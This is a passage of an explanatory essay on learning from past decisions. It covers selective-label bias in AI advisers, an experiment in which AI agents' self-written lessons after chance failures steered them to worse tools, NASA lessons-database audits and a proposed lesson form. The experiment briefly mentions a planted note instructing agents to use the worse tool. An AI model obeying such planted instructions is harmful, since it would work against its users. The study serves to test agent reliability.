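The problem also affects AI advisers that learn from an institution's past decisions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a model trained on the observed outcomes predicts something narrower than its users think. Suppose a panel approves 60 of 100 proposals and 9 of the 60 fail. A model trained on those 60 learns to predict failure among proposals that a panel had already judged promising, where the failure rate was 15 per cent. If staff then use it to screen every new proposal, it may underestimate the risk of those the panel would have refused.

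The cheapest remedy is to follow up a sample of refusals, since a refused programme may go ahead with another funder and a rejected job applicant may do well or badly elsewhere. This evidence is better than none, but it is imperfect because the other funder may provide more money or better staff.

An institution can also approve a few refused cases at random and track the outcomes. With the panel's payoffs, the expected loss from approving a programme is 50*p* − 10, where *p* is the chance of failure. The loss is 1.0 at 0.22 and 20 at 0.60, so the institution should sample from cases just above the refusal threshold, where it loses little and is least sure of its judgement. It shouldn't experiment where a mistake could put someone in serious danger.

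*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses existing differences between decision-makers, since a case that one person refuses might have gone to someone who would approve it. In a hypothetical example, two panels each receive 100 similar proposals by lot. The strict panel approves 50, of which 5 fail, and the lenient panel approves 70, of which 8 fail. If the lenient panel approves everything the strict one would, about 3 of its 20 extra approvals fail. This 15 per cent failure rate is below the 20 per cent threshold, so the strict panel appears to refuse programmes that are worth approving. Results from so few cases would need confirmation over several years.

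Agreement among experts is another clue. The 2018 paper proposes learning from people's judgements where they are very confident, and from outcomes elsewhere. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) later tested this by simulating a child-maltreatment hotline, where the outcome is known only if staff take up a call. Combining the two sources worked best in every simulation except the one designed to make the method fail. In practice, experts may agree because they share a prejudice, and their refusals then hide the evidence against it.

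Recording the reasons for a refusal, including impressions from an interview, also helps by giving a later reviewer more to compare. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers a judge who notices something missing from the data. Without further assumptions, researchers can then only narrow the answer to a range. Institutions often document refusals briefly because they require no further action, but they need to record refusals in at least as much detail as approvals to learn from them.

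### When an AI turns bad luck into a lesson

Some AI agents write lessons after each task and read them before the next. If the outcome was partly luck, that luck may influence a later decision through the lesson. In October 2026 Nakayashiki tested this with 256 invented office tasks, such as exporting sales data or sending invoices. Each task had two tools that cost the same. In a log of 180 to 365 runs per tool, one tool had succeeded 80 to 93 per cent of the time and the other 50 to 70 per cent. The gap was too large for one more success or failure to change which tool had the better record.

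The experiment had three steps:

1. Nakayashiki scripted a previous run that used either the better or the worse tool, and assigned it a success or a passing technical failure.
2. A model wrote a lesson from that run, with instructions adapted from ReasoningBank, an existing memory system for agents. ReasoningBank uses one instruction after a success and another after a failure.
3. A fresh session of the same model received the full log, the previous result and one memory item, then chose which tool to call first.

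The memory item was either the lesson or an irrelevant fact, so comparing the two isolates what the lesson added. Nakayashiki published and timestamped the plan, materials and analysis code before the main run, which left little room to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. Eleven models gave 90,084 valid answers.

After the better tool failed by chance, the models chose the worse one in 11.6 per cent of next runs when they had the lesson from that failure, and in 0.4 per cent when they had either the irrelevant note or a lesson written from a success. The failure lesson had this effect only when the models were also told of the failure. When the previous run had succeeded, models with the same lesson chose the worse tool 0.2 per cent of the time.

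The models differed greatly. The table gives the percentage of next runs in which each chose the worse tool after a chance failure.

| Model | Lesson, original instruction | Irrelevant note | Lesson, told to judge the decision | Lesson, same instruction for both outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1 | 4.3 | 33.1 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7 | 0 | 16.0 | 3.1 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9 | 0 | 18.4 | 15.2 |
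| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5 | 0 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.1 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3.1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 11 | 11.6 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 3.1 |

The last two columns show the results of two changes to the writing instruction. The first added three sentences telling the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, not to treat a single outcome as proof, and to recommend a different action only if the decision had been unsound. The second replaced ReasoningBank's two instructions with a single instruction for both outcomes and allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change. Both changes lowered the average, but neither worked for every model, and Mistral Large 4's results hardly changed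 with either.

Some lessons show how the mistake can arise. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that when one backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other in the same run. That is sensible advice for an emergency, but in the next session the agent applied it to a new run and started with the worse tool. Claude Opus 5.5 instead wrote that "one failure is expected variance" and advised keeping the better tool. Kimi K3 was misled by its own lessons in one run in eight, even though it never obeyed a planted note that told it, without giving a reason, to use the worse tool.

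Some switches may have been reasonable. In half of the tasks, the log included a statement that failures were independent, so one failure had no bearing on the next run. The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points in those tasks and 18 points in the others, where the tool could plausibly still have been broken. The tasks in the two groups were different, so the comparison doesn't prove that the statement caused the difference, but adding such a statement to a log takes almost no effort.

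Lucky successes did less harm. After the worse tool had succeeded, models chose it again 0.4 per cent of the time with the lesson and 0.3 per cent with the irrelevant note. The log may have protected the models, since the evidence in it clearly favoured the other tool. An institution without such a log of its past decisions might be more easily misled by a lucky success.

The experiment covered one lesson, read once, before a choice between two tools. Real agents collect many lessons, which could make the problem better or worse. The experiment also had no memory item that repeated the failure without advice, so it can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of mentioning the failure again. Most importantly for institutions, none of the failures was a sign that a tool had become worse. An instruction that makes a model ignore bad luck might also make it ignore a true warning,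 and Nakayashiki didn't test that.

### Lessons databases that staff seldom used

NASA was collecting lessons long before AI agents were, and its experience is unusually well documented. Its Lessons Learned Information System, a searchable online database, dates from the mid-1990s. After NASA lost two Mars spacecraft, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed all of NASA's programme and project managers. GAO's *NASA* (2002) reports that 27 per cent had not known the database existed and 43 per cent had submitted nothing to it in two years. Just over half found the database's lessons useful less than a quarter of the time.

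The database held more than 900 lessons, and staff never checked whether old ones still applied. One official said reading them all took about two weeks. Managers wanted more lessons from successes, and some feared that reporting a mistake would harm their careers. "People are never rewarded for telling about how they screwed-up," one wrote. Managers preferred to learn from reviews, colleagues and mentors.

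Ten years later, little had improved. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) surveyed the managers of 28 missions launched since 2005. Sixteen had used the database, but only six called it useful. One who found nothing helpful said "we were able to say that we had checked this box". Twelve managers had contributed to the database.

The database cost $782,000 in 2011, but more funding didn't reliably produce more lessons. Over three years, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory contributed 35 lessons with $70,000, while the Glenn Research Center contributed 5 with about $470,000, although some of Glenn's money paid for work that served the whole agency. NASA had also loosened its rules so that, from 2007, managers had to record lessons only when a project closed, when people who remembered its early decisions might already have left.

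Some managers had better reasons for not using the database. They built one-of-a-kind equipment or applied what they learned directly to the next satellite in a series. The audits measured use and opinions of the database but not whether any lesson prevented a failure, and NASA's chief engineer still considered the system worth its cost. But lessons can help only if people read them. An AI assistant that searches the database could find relevant entries in seconds, though it would also bring outdated entries into more decisions.

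GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at the defence, homeland security and veterans' departments and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. Official guidance expects agencies to share what they learn through a common online repository, but none of the four was systematically collecting lessons. Officials said their policies didn't require it, and all four agencies agreed to add a requirement. NASA had such a requirement for years and it wasn't enough, so the agencies will also need to make the lessons short, easy to find and part of work that staff already do.

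### A form for a lesson

The form below is for a lesson from the panel's failed programme. Nobody has tested it, but each field is meant to address a weakness in the experiments or audits.

| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | One action, and when it applies | Before extending a pilot to new sites, compare the staff's experience at both |
| Evidence | The documents, and how the fault led to the result | Staffing plan, page 6; the sites with the newest staff missed their targets by most |
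| Number of cases | Successes as well as failures, and cases without the fault | Of four programmes with inexperienced staff, two failed; of six with experienced staff, one failed. No data on refused programmes |
| Was the decision sound? | The grade given before the outcome was known, and the ex ante regret | Suboptimal but defensible; 0 by the median, 1.0 by the mean |
| What would count against it | A result that would change the advice | Three more programmes with inexperienced staff meet their targets |
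| Where it takes effect | The form, rule or training that changes, and who changes it | The head of programmes adds a staffing question to the proposal form |
| Expiry date | When the lesson lapses unless someone renews it | December 2028, or after five more programmes if that is sooner |

The number of cases should limit how strong the advice is. In the example, two of the four programmes with inexperienced staff failed, compared with one of the other six. If experience made no difference, at least two of the three failures would still fall among the programmes with inexperienced staff one time in three. This evidence justifies adding a question to a form, but not banning inexperienced staff.

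If the decision was sound and the failure was bad luck, the right entry may be "No change", although a run of such failures could show that the panel's estimates are too low.

When a lesson reaches its expiry date, its owner should check it against the cases since it was written and renew, change or retire it. A lesson about a rare disaster may need to be renewed for decades even if no new case occurs. The institution should move retired lessons to an archive that AI assistants don't search by default, and note why it stopped relying on them.
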